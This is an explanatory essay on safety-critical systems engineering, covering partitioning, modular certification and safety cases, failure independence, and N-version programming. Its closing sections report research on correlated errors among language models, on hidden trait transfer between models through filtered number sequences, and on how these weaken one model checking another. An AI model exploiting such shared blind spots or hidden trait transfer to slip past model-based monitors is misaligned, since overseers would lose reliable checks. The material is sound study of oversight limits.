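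Rushby advises against letting functions share a computer without partitioning, even if all of them were developed to level A. Some people have suggested allowing this because all the functions are trustworthy, but showing that a program has no unintended effects is generally much harder than showing that it does its own job. A program might corrupt another's memory while working perfectly itself, so its own tests would not detect the problem. Teams that tested their programs separately may never have considered the new ways that sharing lets one program affect another.

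The partitioning mechanism must be developed to at least the level of the most critical function it protects, much as in a car. All the functions share this mechanism, and Nicholson and colleagues repeat a warning that the units that manage isolation may introduce common cause failures. A product that conforms to ARINC 653 may still have weak partitioning. According to the software verification company Rapita Systems, the standard defines the interfaces and functions of partitioning but gives no assurance that a particular implementation is robust.

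### Concorde's tyres and the limits of modular certification

Good partitioning raises the possibility of certifying each component once and reusing the result in many aircraft. *Modular Certification* (Rushby, 2001; revised 2002) examines whether this would work. At the time, regulators certified each aircraft as a whole. Engineers informally reused arguments about similar components, but they had no defined interfaces between the argument for a component and the argument for the aircraft.

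Rushby calls the component X and the rest of the aircraft Y. In the most ambitious version of modular certification, the supplier establishes the properties of X in isolation, the manufacturer does the same for Y, and a third argument combines them. The third argument has to take less work than examining X and Y together, and be just as safe.

Suppose that Y is Concorde and X is its tyres. In normal operation the tyres have a mechanical interface with the aircraft, through the wheels, and a thermal one, because hot tyres give off heat after the undercarriage retracts. The supplier can use these interfaces to derive requirements, such as carrying the aircraft's weight, surviving the length and speed of its takeoff run, and dispersing water. A supplier could test all of this thoroughly without learning that a disintegrating tyre can penetrate the fuel tanks in the wing, because the fragments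 cross no declared interface. The same tyre might pose no such hazard on an aircraft with its tanks elsewhere, so the only way to identify the hazard is to examine the tyre and the aircraft together.

Rushby concludes that modular certification in its most general form is infeasible. Engineers design interfaces for normal operation, but much of certification concerns what happens when components malfunction, and a malfunction can spread along a path that nobody designed. The single example of Concorde is enough to show that a list of declared interfaces can miss some of what passes between two components.

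Even a software component cannot be certified in isolation. Software does not throw off fragments when it fails, but nobody can judge whether a thrust reverser program is safe without considering the thrust reverser, the engine and the aircraft.

In the version that Rushby defends, X1 and X2 are two programs on a shared computer, and engineers certify each one for use in a particular aircraft. When they examine X1, they know about the aircraft but replace detailed knowledge of X2 with a set of assumptions about it. They do the same for X2, then show that each program satisfies the assumptions made about it. This is assume-guarantee reasoning, which computer scientists already used to prove that programs work correctly. The resulting certificate isn't valid in every aircraft, but a supplier can change the inside of a program without forcing everyone else to start again, provided that the program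 still satisfies their assumptions. The declared interfaces of Kelly's safety case modules involve a similar trade-off.

The reasoning is circular, since X1's guarantee depends on X2's and X2's on X1's, and circular arguments can lead to false conclusions. Rushby points to a rule by the computer scientist Kenneth McMillan that avoids this problem, and reports a machine-checked proof that the rule is sound. That proof covers ordinary verification, where each component has a single assumption and guarantee. Certification needs more than this, and Rushby left formal treatment of the larger scheme to future work.

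### The engine controller and the thrust reverser

Suppose one program controls an engine and another controls its thrust reverser. The reverser normally uses sensor data from the engine controller. Proving that the two programs work together when neither has failed is not enough for certification, because the reverser must also be safe after the engine controller fails.

Each program therefore needs normal assumptions about what the other does when it works and abnormal assumptions about what the other does when it has failed. The reverser program's normal assumption might be that it receives correct, recent engine data, and its abnormal assumption only that the data can be missing, old or corrupt. So it checks the integrity and age of the data and does something safe if they are unusable.

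In the best case, a program behaves safely without assuming anything about the others, even if they send the most misleading data possible. Many programs need some small assumption. For example, the reverser may have to assume that the engine controller never completely loses control of the engine. Rushby considers this a small burden, because certifying the engine requires establishing it anyway.

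Engineers then have to prove three properties for the software, under every combination of internal and external faults that they have declared possible:

- **Safe function:** the component does its own job safely. An engine controller must control the engine safely even when the reverser has failed.
- **True guarantees:** the component delivers at least one of the normal or abnormal guarantees on which others rely.
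- **Controlled failure:** a fault in one component does not lead to a worse fault in another.

Controlled failure prevents what Rushby calls a domino effect. Suppose the engine controller loses a sensor and stops sending fresh data. The reverser then falls back to a safe mode and stops reporting its position. If the engine controller responds to the missing position data by shutting down the engine, the original fault has spread through the reverser and back to the engine controller, where it causes a more serious failure.

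Rushby rules this out by numbering the guarantees. The normal guarantee is level 0, and weaker guarantees have higher numbers. Internal faults have severity levels on a similar scale. Engineers must show that if a component has internal faults at level *i*, and every component it interacts with delivers a guarantee at level *i* or better, then it too delivers a guarantee at level *i* or better. In the example, a level 1 fault in the engine controller may push both programs down to level 1, but the reverser's reduced service must not push the engine controller down to level 2. (A proof of controlled failure also covers true guarantees, so engineers need not prove that property separately.)

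The argument assumes that a failed program can affect another only through the declared assumptions and guarantees. If the failed engine controller can overwrite the reverser's private memory, the reverser's checks on incoming data may no longer run. The engine controller cannot be relied on to prevent this, because its failure may also have disabled the code meant to keep it within its own memory. Partitioning therefore has to come from mechanisms outside the program, and engineers must certify those mechanisms separately.

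Nobody can trust a failed engine controller to leave other programs' memory alone, but Rushby argues that it may still deliver an abnormal guarantee because it has several parts, which need not all fail together. If the software fails, a mechanical backup might control the engine or at least shut it down safely. The backup has to survive the software's failure, so partitioning is necessary inside the component as well as around it.

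Rushby recommends interfaces between programs in which data may flow both ways but neither program can hold up the other. If the engine controller waited for the reverser to acknowledge each message, which might seem safer, a failed reverser could leave it waiting indefinitely. A program should be ready to continue with old data or none.

### Bad data through a declared interface

Partitioning would not have prevented a 2008 accident near Learmonth, Australia. *Identify Safety Issues in Integration of Complex Digital Systems* (Wilkinson, Hall and colleagues, 2020), a report for the FAA, describes how a faulty unit on a Qantas A330 sent spikes of false data about the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The flight control system acted on the data and pitched the aircraft abruptly downwards. Fifty-three people went to hospital, 12 of them with serious injuries.

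The false data arrived through an interface meant to carry angle-of-attack data. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the flight control system did not check adequately whether the values were reasonable. In Rushby's terms, the system's abnormal assumptions did not cover the way the other unit failed. Wilkinson and colleagues found this typical of integration accidents, in which the components that receive an error respond exactly as their requirements specify. Testing software against those requirements will not expose the problem, because the requirements are incomplete.

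Rushby's method is thus only as good as the engineers' list of possible failures, which has to stay short enough to check. Rushby accepts that the approach is impractical for components that depend on one another in strong or complex ways. He compares these dependencies to strong coupling and interactive complexity, the two properties that the sociologist Charles Perrow blamed for catastrophic accidents. Strong coupling might make controlled failure hard to prove, and interactive complexity might make the list of assumptions too long and complicated to manage.

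## What must a modular safety case declare at its interfaces?

Rushby wanted the engineers of each program to write down what they assume about the other programs. Safety engineers have a similar task when they write a modular safety case, because the argument in one module often depends on claims, evidence or context in another. Kelly proposed a list of what each module should declare, with shared avionics computers in mind.

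### The seven items of an interface

Kelly's interface has seven items. The examples here are for an imaginary module about the parking brake's software:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Claims that the module supports | The software orders a release only on a valid signal from the switch |
| 2. Evidence that it presents | Results of code analysis and tests |
| 3. Context that it defines | The supply voltage stays between 9 and 16 volts |
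| 4. Claims that still need support from some other module | The switch sends no release signal unless someone presses it |
| 5. Claims that it borrows from a named module | The operating system keeps the seat-belt chime out of the brake's memory |
| 6. Evidence that it borrows from a named module | The processor maker's fault tests |
| 7. Context that it borrows from a named module | The car parks on slopes of up to 20 percent |

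This resembles assume-guarantee reasoning. The module guarantees the claims it supports and relies on everything it borrows or still needs. Its own evidence and context instead constrain the other modules, which must not contradict them.

Authors can leave some claims off the list, because many are only intermediate steps that nobody else needs. But Kelly requires them to list all context and evidence, however deep in the argument it appears. If the voltage range were mentioned only beside a minor claim about one test, an engineer who saw just the main claim would think the software suitable for any car, including one whose battery drops to 6 volts when the engine starts. Evidence can also contain hidden assumptions, because every safety analysis includes some model of the system, and another module's analysis may use a different one. Kelly cites the Ariane 5 rocket as an example of what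 can happen when engineers reuse a component without declaring such assumptions.

### Away goals

An away goal is a claim that one module uses and another module supports. Authors draw it as an ordinary goal with the name of the supporting module at the bottom. They cannot develop the argument for it in the module that uses it, so readers have to look for that argument in the supporting module.

In Kelly's example, the top claim is that a system is acceptably safe, and the argument covers each of its safety-related functions, A, B and C, in turn. For function A, the diagram points to a separate module that contains the whole argument. For function B, it uses an away goal, which points to one claim in B's module. The claim about function C has no support yet, so it has a diamond underneath and goes into the interface as needing support.

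The diagram contains one more away goal, that all the functions are independent. A hollow arrow connects it to the strategy as context. This claim doesn't show that any function is safe, but arguing about the functions separately is justified only if it holds. If a fault in function A can disable function B, the modules for A and B might each contain a correct argument about their own function in isolation while the system as a whole is unsafe.

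Kelly does not expand the argument for independence in the example. The away goal only requires the safety case to name the module that contains that argument. A reviewer still has to open the module and judge whether its evidence is sound, and every claim about A, B and C in the other modules depends on that evidence.

### Joining two modules

Kelly gives three steps for joining a pair of modules:

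1. Match the goals. The engineers look for claims in one module that support what the other module needs, and then do the same in the opposite direction.
2. Check consistency. If they find a match, they confirm that the context and evidence of the two modules do not conflict.
3. Resolve the references. They check that every claim, item of evidence or piece of context that one module borrows from the other actually exists there.

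If a match is only partial, the engineers need further modules to complete the support. Two modules may also support each other, provided they do so in separate branches of the argument and no claim ends up supporting itself.

The engineers then record the result in a contract. It lists the modules, which claim supports which, the context and evidence they found to be consistent, and the references they resolved. If someone later rewrites one module, the others can stay as they are as long as the contract still holds.

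Matching goals and resolving references are fairly mechanical. The consistency check is harder because different teams describe the same system in different ways. One team might use failure modes and effects analysis, which starts with the ways a component can fail and works out the consequences. Another might use a fault tree, which starts with a hazard and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. A shorted transistor might appear in both analyses, and someone has to confirm that the two teams made compatible assumptions about it.

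One module's evidence can also conflict with another module's context. For example, an analyst may simplify a calculation by treating two components as independent when the system model in another module shows that one depends on the other. If neither module contains an explicit claim about independence, matching their goals will not reveal the problem.

Authors can make the check easier by restricting the context no more than necessary. In Kelly's example, one module assumes an operating temperature of 10 to 20°C and another assumes 20 to 30°C, so they are compatible only at exactly 20°C. Kelly also advises authors to specify the result they need from another module and leave the method open. If the brake module requires only that no other program can write into its memory, and doesn't name a particular memory protection chip, the manufacturer can replace that hardware without changing the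 brake module's argument.

### Three changes to one system

Kelly recommends testing a proposed division before relying on it, by imagining likely changes and tracing which modules each one would affect. In Kelly's example, a system runs two applications, and its safety case has separate modules for application A, application B, the interactions between them, and the system as a whole.

Suppose first that programmers rewrite application A but it still meets all the obligations in its contracts. Only A's module needs revision, not the other three. Kelly calls this a local change.

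If the new version of A also interacts with B differently, the change is non-local, and engineers have to revise the interaction module as well. They can leave B's module alone if the revised interaction module still gives B the same assurances.

The third change alters how the system manages memory, which gives the applications new ways to interfere with each other by accident. All four modules may need revision, even though nobody has edited A or B. The interaction module certainly needs it, its assurances to A and B may no longer hold, and even the top-level claim about safe interaction may have to change. Kelly calls this an architectural change and finds it unsurprising that altering a basic service has such wide effects.

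### A generic case for an avionics computer

Kelly also reworked C. H. Pygott's 1999 template, a complete safety argument for an integrated avionics system. For a computer with two applications, the reworked case has 14 modules. Ten of them hold whatever applications the computer runs, so engineers would ideally argue them only once. These include modules on the compiler, the hardware, access to processor time and memory, fault handling, and the rules for which applications may run together. The other four depend on the configuration. Two cover one application each, one covers the interactions between the applications, and one covers the particular combination installed.

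The application arguments depend above all on the once-for-all module about non-interference, which contains the argument that applications cannot disturb one another by accident. That argument might rely on how the computer partitions memory and processor time. Without this module, the argument for each application would have to cover everything that every other application might do to it.

Engineers cannot argue once for all about intended interactions, because these depend on which applications are present, but they can argue once for all about the platform's part in them. If application A sends a value to application B over a data bus, the argument that A sends the right value belongs in the configuration-dependent interaction module, while the argument that the bus does not corrupt that value can go in a once-for-all module about the platform. Some interference is harder to classify.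 In an example Kelly takes from a European railway standard, a failed processor floods a shared bus with messages, causing an unintended interaction through an intentional connection.

If programmers modify one application and its module's interface stays the same, the other 13 modules need no change. If they add a third application, engineers have to write a module for it and update the two modules on interactions and configuration, but the other 12 stay the same. A new type of hardware affects more of the case, including the module on the integrity of the data bus. Kelly got these results by working through the diagram, and no regulator had yet recertified a system this way.

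### What happened on a real programme

The Industrial Avionics Working Group, the consortium that tried modular safety cases on a military aircraft's mission computer, used Kelly's notation and found parts of it hard to apply. *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, by Fenn, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, describes the difficulties and proposes changes.

Kelly had suggested recording each contract as a table, and the engineers were unsure what the tables were meant to cover. A table could record that a claim in one module supported a claim in another, but it had no place to explain why. That explanation might need an argument with its own assumptions. The tables were also separate from the GSN diagrams, so someone reading a diagram could not see how the modules were linked.

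Inside a module, readers also couldn't tell whether a claim marked as undeveloped was waiting for support from another module or was unfinished. If authors instead named the supporting module, they had to revise their own module whenever the support came from somewhere else.

The Working Group solved this by making each contract a small GSN module. The claim that needs support points to the contract, and the contract points to the claim that provides the support. Engineers can then change the source of the support by editing only the contract. The contract can also include a strategy and a justification.

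Fenn and colleagues' example shows why the contract needs more than a pair of matching claims. The applications module depends on the claim that the architecture prevents undesired communication between applications. The architecture module's claim about partitioning seems to match, but a context note lower down in that module limits the evidence to two partitions, p and q. The claim doesn't support an application in any other partition, so whoever writes the contract has to find this limit and include it.

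The Working Group also had to stop expecting the modules' contexts to match, which Fenn and colleagues considered unrealistic for modules written independently about very different subjects. The architecture module may refer to operating system modes that the applications module's writers know nothing about, but they can still use its partitioning claim. Fenn and colleagues proposed instead that a supporting claim must satisfy the claim it supports within that claim's context, and that it must be possible for all the modules' contexts to be true at once. They left the question of how to argue this for further work.

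The engineers could declare a dependency only if they knew about it. Fenn and colleagues' account of the whole trial describes how the team recorded "dependency-guarantee relationships" for the software. Each one links a property that a component guarantees to what the component needs from others to achieve it. One component's guarantee can satisfy another's dependency, so the relationships form a chain. A missing dependency in the chain can invalidate the argument.

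The team looked for dependencies by hand in existing design documents and judged that this gave enough confidence for that computer's assurance level. They thought a higher-risk system would need a more formal method. Diagrams with many modules soon became too complicated to follow, so they placed modules inside other modules and restricted which ones could refer to one another.

### The current standard

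The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) includes contract modules like those the avionics companies proposed. Version 3 is still current. The software vendor Adelard lists it as the latest version in *Goal structuring notation*, and *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momčilović, 2025), a research tool updated in January 2026, also uses it.

The standard allows contracts to be written as tables, but recommends a GSN module when the claims do not match exactly. It also adds a fourth step to Kelly's three, in which engineers confirm that the supporting claims are sufficient. In one of its examples, a property must hold seven days a week. If the context of the supporting claim limits that claim to Monday to Friday, the contract is invalid, even if the evidence for those five days is good.

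The standard has a weaker version of Kelly's rule about exposing everything. An interface must include all the context for the claims it lists, but only the evidence the author chooses to make public. Authors may also publish different interfaces for different readers, for example to protect a supplier's intellectual property. This makes it easier for competing companies to contribute to one safety case. It also means that two modules could contain contradictory safety analyses that an engineer with only the published interfaces could not detect.

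Even the requirement to publish all relevant context depends on the author knowing what is relevant, which the standard describes as extremely difficult for complex systems. Checklists can catch familiar mistakes, such as two teams using different units of measurement, but may miss subtler ones, such as a test computer whose processor runs at a different speed from the product's.

### Accidents in which no component fails

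The safety engineer Nancy Leveson's work raises a more basic objection to dividing a safety argument. She regards safety as an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to the whole system and cannot be reduced to the properties of its components. *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016) quotes one of her examples, a machine whose power must never be on while its access door is open. The power supply and the door can both work perfectly and the machine can still injure somebody. The safety requirement concerns the relationship between them, so evidence about each one separately cannot show that the machine meets it.

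Leveson's *Software System Safety* (2004) distinguishes component failure accidents from system accidents, which arise from interactions between components and may involve no failure. The parked car that rolls while both its computers work as designed is a system accident. According to *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), component failures still cause many losses, but interactions between components that all work as designed are becoming a more common and more important cause.

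Kelly already argued in a 2001 report that a modular safety case can deal with the behaviour of the whole system. The modules about individual components should not be expected to form a complete argument on their own, so the safety case also needs separate modules that examine combinations of components and their interactions.

Pygott's template shows what such modules might contain. It requires evidence that applications will not interact dangerously during start-up, normal operation, changes of mode and shutdown. During start-up, for instance, a program that starts quickly might report a slower one as failed because the slower one has not yet begun to communicate. Enough of these false reports may use up much of the system's spare capacity before any real error has occurred. During normal operation, two programs might each wait for the other to finish. During shutdown, a program that supplies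 data to the engine manager might close too early and leave the engine to run out of control.

Kelly's reply shows that a divided safety case can include interactions. The rule about the power and the door could be the main claim of an interaction module, with tests of an interlock as its evidence. But engineers can write such a module only for an interaction they have thought of. A modular case for Concorde, for example, could have had consistent interfaces throughout and still lacked a module about tyre fragments.

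Finding the interactions is a task for hazard analysis. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* presents System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that looks for unsafe interactions as well as component failures and can begin while the design is still a rough concept. Engineers could use its results to decide which interaction modules to write. It is unknown whether this would make a modular case as safe as one that treats the system as a whole. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins pointed out in 2020 that there was little empirical evidence on the benefits of safety cases of any kind.

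The number of interactions is also a problem. A system with 20 applications has 190 pairs, and some hazards may arise only when three or more applications interact. Engineers cannot write a careful argument about each combination, so they need a reason to dismiss most of them together. In Kelly's avionics case, that reason is non-interference, which comes from the partitioning of the computer. Kelly acknowledges in a footnote that engineers can reason about the parts of a system separately only to the extent that they can assure independence and partitioning in the system itself.

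## What does independence mean, and how often does it hold?

Engineers may split a requirement between two elements, lower an aircraft assurance level, or make a separate safety argument for each module only if certain failures are independent. Statisticians and safety engineers mean different things by "independent".

In statistics, two failures are independent if knowing that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. The probability of both is then the product of their separate probabilities. ISO 26262 defines independence in terms of causes. According to exida, a safety certification company, two elements are independent under the standard's 2011 definitions if no cascading or common cause failure between them could violate a safety goal.

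Elements can be independent in the ISO sense but statistically dependent. Suppose a dead battery stops both the parking brake's computer and its monitoring chip, and the brake stays clamped because the motor has no power either. The failures are statistically dependent because the battery causes both, but the car stays where it is, so the battery does not count against independence in the ISO sense. Test statistics can also make elements look more independent than they are. Even if the computer and the chip never failed together in a year of road tests, they may share a mistake that matters only after a voltage dip, and the tests may never have included one.

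### Dependent failure analysis

Engineers look for shared causes through dependent failure analysis. They take two elements that are supposed to be independent and ask what single event or mistake could defeat both. These are the usual places to look, with examples from the parking brake:

| What the elements may share | How it could release the brake |
|---|---|
| Resources | One power supply feeds both, and a voltage dip makes both malfunction |
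| Inputs | Both read the same switch, which sticks in the release position |
| Environment | Both sit in one housing, and water gets in |
| Tools | One compiler introduces the same error into both programs |
| Developers | One engineer writes both programs and misunderstands the motor |
| Specification | Two teams work from a document that omits restarts |

For each shared cause, the engineers ask whether it could violate the safety goal. If it could, they might remove it, for example by adding a second power supply, or detect it and bring the system to a safe state in time. The analysis produces a list of shared causes, the measures taken against each, and a judgement about whether the elements are independent enough for the proposed split, but usually not a probability.

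### What a few shared failures do to the numbers

Suppose either of two redundant channels is enough to prevent an accident, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are statistically independent, both channels fail together once in a million demands (0.001 × 0.001).

Reliability engineers often adjust this figure with a beta factor, the fraction of a channel's failures that also disable the other channel. With a beta factor of 5%, shared failures occur on 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005 of demands, or once in 20,000. The remaining failures coincide by chance less than once in a million demands, so they hardly affect the total. The pair fails about 50 times as often as the independent calculation predicts, even though only 5% of each channel's failures are shared.

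A third channel would barely help in this simple model, because the shared failures disable it too. Halving the beta factor would almost halve the failure rate of the whole system. But the factor is difficult to estimate when the shared failures come from design mistakes that nobody has found yet.

### Why separately written programs fail together

Two programs can fail on the same inputs even if their programmers never met, used different tools and worked from a perfect specification. In their 1985 NASA report, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee show that this happens whenever some inputs are harder to handle than others.

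Imagine all the programs that a population of programmers might write to one specification. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the proportion of those programs that fail on it. This is the difficulty of the input. The argument then has three steps:

1. A program picked at random fails on input *x* with probability θ(*x*). Averaged over the inputs that occur in use, its failure probability is the mean of θ, which we can call *p*.
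2. If someone picks a second program independently and runs it on the same input, both fail with probability θ(*x*) × θ(*x*).
3. Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is therefore the mean of θ². The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, so:

P(both fail) = *p*² + variance of θ

The first term is the figure for independent failures. A variance can't be negative, so the true figure is never lower than this and equals it only if practically every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, the programs' failures are not independent, even though the programmers worked independently.

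For example, suppose each program fails with probability 0.1 on the same 1% of inputs and never fails on the rest. Its overall failure probability is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, the same as for each channel above. Two programs fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, which is 100 times what it would be if they failed independently. When the first program fails, the input must be in that 1%, so the chance that the second fails too is 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000.

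Majority voting can even be less reliable than a single program. Suppose the average failure probability is still 0.001, but hard inputs are only 0.125% of the total and 80% of programs fail on each of them. A majority of three programs then fails on about 90% of the hard inputs, while a single program fails on 80% of them on average. Eckhardt and Lee count a system failure whenever a majority of versions fail on the same input, even if their wrong answers differ.

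In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to programs written by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the variance becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub> + covariance of θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub>

The covariance can also be negative: if the inputs that are hard for method A are easy for method B, the two programs can fail together less often than independence predicts. In the example, if each method had its own 1% of hard inputs and the two groups did not overlap, the programs would never fail together. Different methods are therefore useful to the extent that they have trouble with different inputs, and using two programming languages, for example, helps little if the difficult part is the geometry.

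### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Engineers were using separately written versions of the same program, a method called N-version programming, before anyone tested whether the versions fail independently. The Airbus A310 had two programs for its slats and flaps, and a Swedish railway system turned its signals red if its two programs disagreed.

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program to one specification. The program examined simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could not discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same common mistakes from every version. Knight and Leveson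 then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two tests eight failed at once. If the failures had been independent, we would expect about 126 such tests, given the individual failure rates. The observed number was 100 standard deviations above that. One program from each university failed on the same 325 tests, compared with about two expected by chance.

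About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision they had to use. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attribute these mistakes to gaps in the programmers' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, since the specification was clear on both points.

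Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, quote their objections that the programming process was casual, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. The critics also cited their own experiment with six programs, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

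Knight and Leveson reply that counting identical faults is irrelevant, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no sign that the critics had tested for independence in the six-program experiment. Their own programs also had lower failure rates than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. A later NASA study of 20 programs from four universities is more convincing than any of these replies. It used a development method close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics was on the team. It also found that the failures were not independent.

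Redundancy still helped. In the original experiment, a single program failed on average 700 times in a million tests, and a group of three failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed about once. Knight and Leveson claimed only that calculations based on independence may greatly overstate the benefit of N-version programming, not that it doesn't work. Their evidence comes from a single problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines.

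### Ariane 5, flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains the cause. The rocket had two inertial reference systems, which measure its movement and orientation. They had identical hardware and software, and one was active while the other ran as a backup.

Engineers had taken the software almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One function aligned the system before launch. It was useless after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds because on Ariane 4 this made it easier to restart an interrupted countdown. The function calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The value stayed well below that limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

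The conversion failed in the backup first, and the backup shut itself down. About 0.05 seconds later the active system did the same. It sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated the data as flight measurements and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned sharply and broke up.

Both units were physically healthy when they shut down, but they had the same software mistake and received the same motion as input, so the beta factor for this failure was effectively 100%. The specification required the processor to stop after any such error. The Inquiry Board traced this requirement to a habit of considering only random hardware failures, for which switching to the backup is a sensible response.

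Having a second team write different software for the backup might not have saved Ariane 5. The project partners had agreed to leave the rocket's trajectory out of the specification, so the second team could easily have made the same assumption about horizontal velocity. The final system simulations used software in place of the real inertial reference systems. The Inquiry Board recommended assuming that software is faulty until the best available methods show it to be correct.

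### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Extra versions of a program are now easy to produce, and according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun experimenting with many versions written by language models. Developers also ask several models the same question and take a vote, or use one model to judge another's answers. How well these methods work depends on how often the models make mistakes on the same inputs.

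*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Part of that gap arises because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but shared errors harm a voting system just as much whatever their cause. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

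Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more in their errors, even after allowing for shared developers, architectures and sizes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. It also found that mistakes became more similar as capability rose, including between models from different developers.

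Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested much newer models as judges that choose the better of two answers. They convert the average correlation between errors, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges: *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). On 400 pairs of answers from a standard benchmark, they found:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
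|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 smaller open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| 6 frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| The 6 frontier and 5 open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three frontier models come from different companies, yet they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. Frontier judges from different companies were about as correlated as those from the same company. Pairing a frontier model with a smaller one reduced the correlation to 0.07, but the smaller models were wrong much more often, so the mixed group's vote was less accurate than that of the three frontier models.

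On one benchmark, question difficulty explained little of the models' tendency to make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would predict less than one. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with the 94% predicted under independence. Difficulty, measured by how much the people disagreed, explained only 7% of that gap. Hossain and colleagues likewise found almost no change on this benchmark after adjusting for the questions that smaller models found hard.

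This is still compatible with Eckhardt and Lee's model, in which difficulty means difficulty for the population that produces the versions. Some questions seem to be hard for frontier models in particular. Kohli's result may also overstate the problem, because in half of the unanimous mistakes the models called a pair of sentences contradictory when the people did not. The models may have applied a stricter standard of consistency, but this is still a shared error for anyone using their votes to predict what people would say.

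### How traits pass from one model to another

Two models can share a flaw because one learned it from the other. Cloud and colleagues discovered a form of this, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and separators, then train a "student" model on the rest. After training, the student is more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

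Cloud and colleagues attribute this to the teacher and student starting from the same weights, the numbers that determine what a network computes. Under certain conditions, training a student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs then moves its weights toward the teacher's, which can transfer unrelated traits. This can happen even when the outputs never mention those traits, so a filter that looks for mentions of cats would not catch it.

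Later experiments show that a shared starting point often matters a great deal but isn't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what teacher and student had in common and counted the students that became more likely to name the animal than any student in a control group. With small Pythia models, 97% of students did so when teacher and student began as the same model, and the median increase among those students was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. In the OLMo family, different models that shared starting weights showed no more transfer than those that did not.

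Subliminal learning is weak or absent between model families. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while the Llama student did so in a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. Tang and colleagues cite other studies in which preferences did cross between families through ordinary text, which can carry much more information than numbers can.

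It is unclear how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it largely disappeared when they changed the instructions at the start of the conversation, and that it vanished when they trained all the student's weights instead of a small add-on. But Tang and colleagues found transfer when training all the weights of a small model. This evidence is enough to list shared starting weights and training on another model's outputs as possible causes in a dependent failure analysis, but not enough to estimate a beta factor.

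### Using one model to check another

Suppose one model checks another, and each is wrong on 8% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.64% of cases. With the 0.56 correlation that Hossain and colleagues measured, both are wrong on nearly 5%. The checker is right on 92% of cases overall, but it is wrong on about 60% of the cases it is meant to catch, where the other model is wrong.

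The checker is still worth having because it catches about 40% of the errors. But a safety case can't multiply the two error rates together, and an argument that stacks several AI safeguards can't multiply theirs either. Agreement between the models is also weaker evidence than it appears. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

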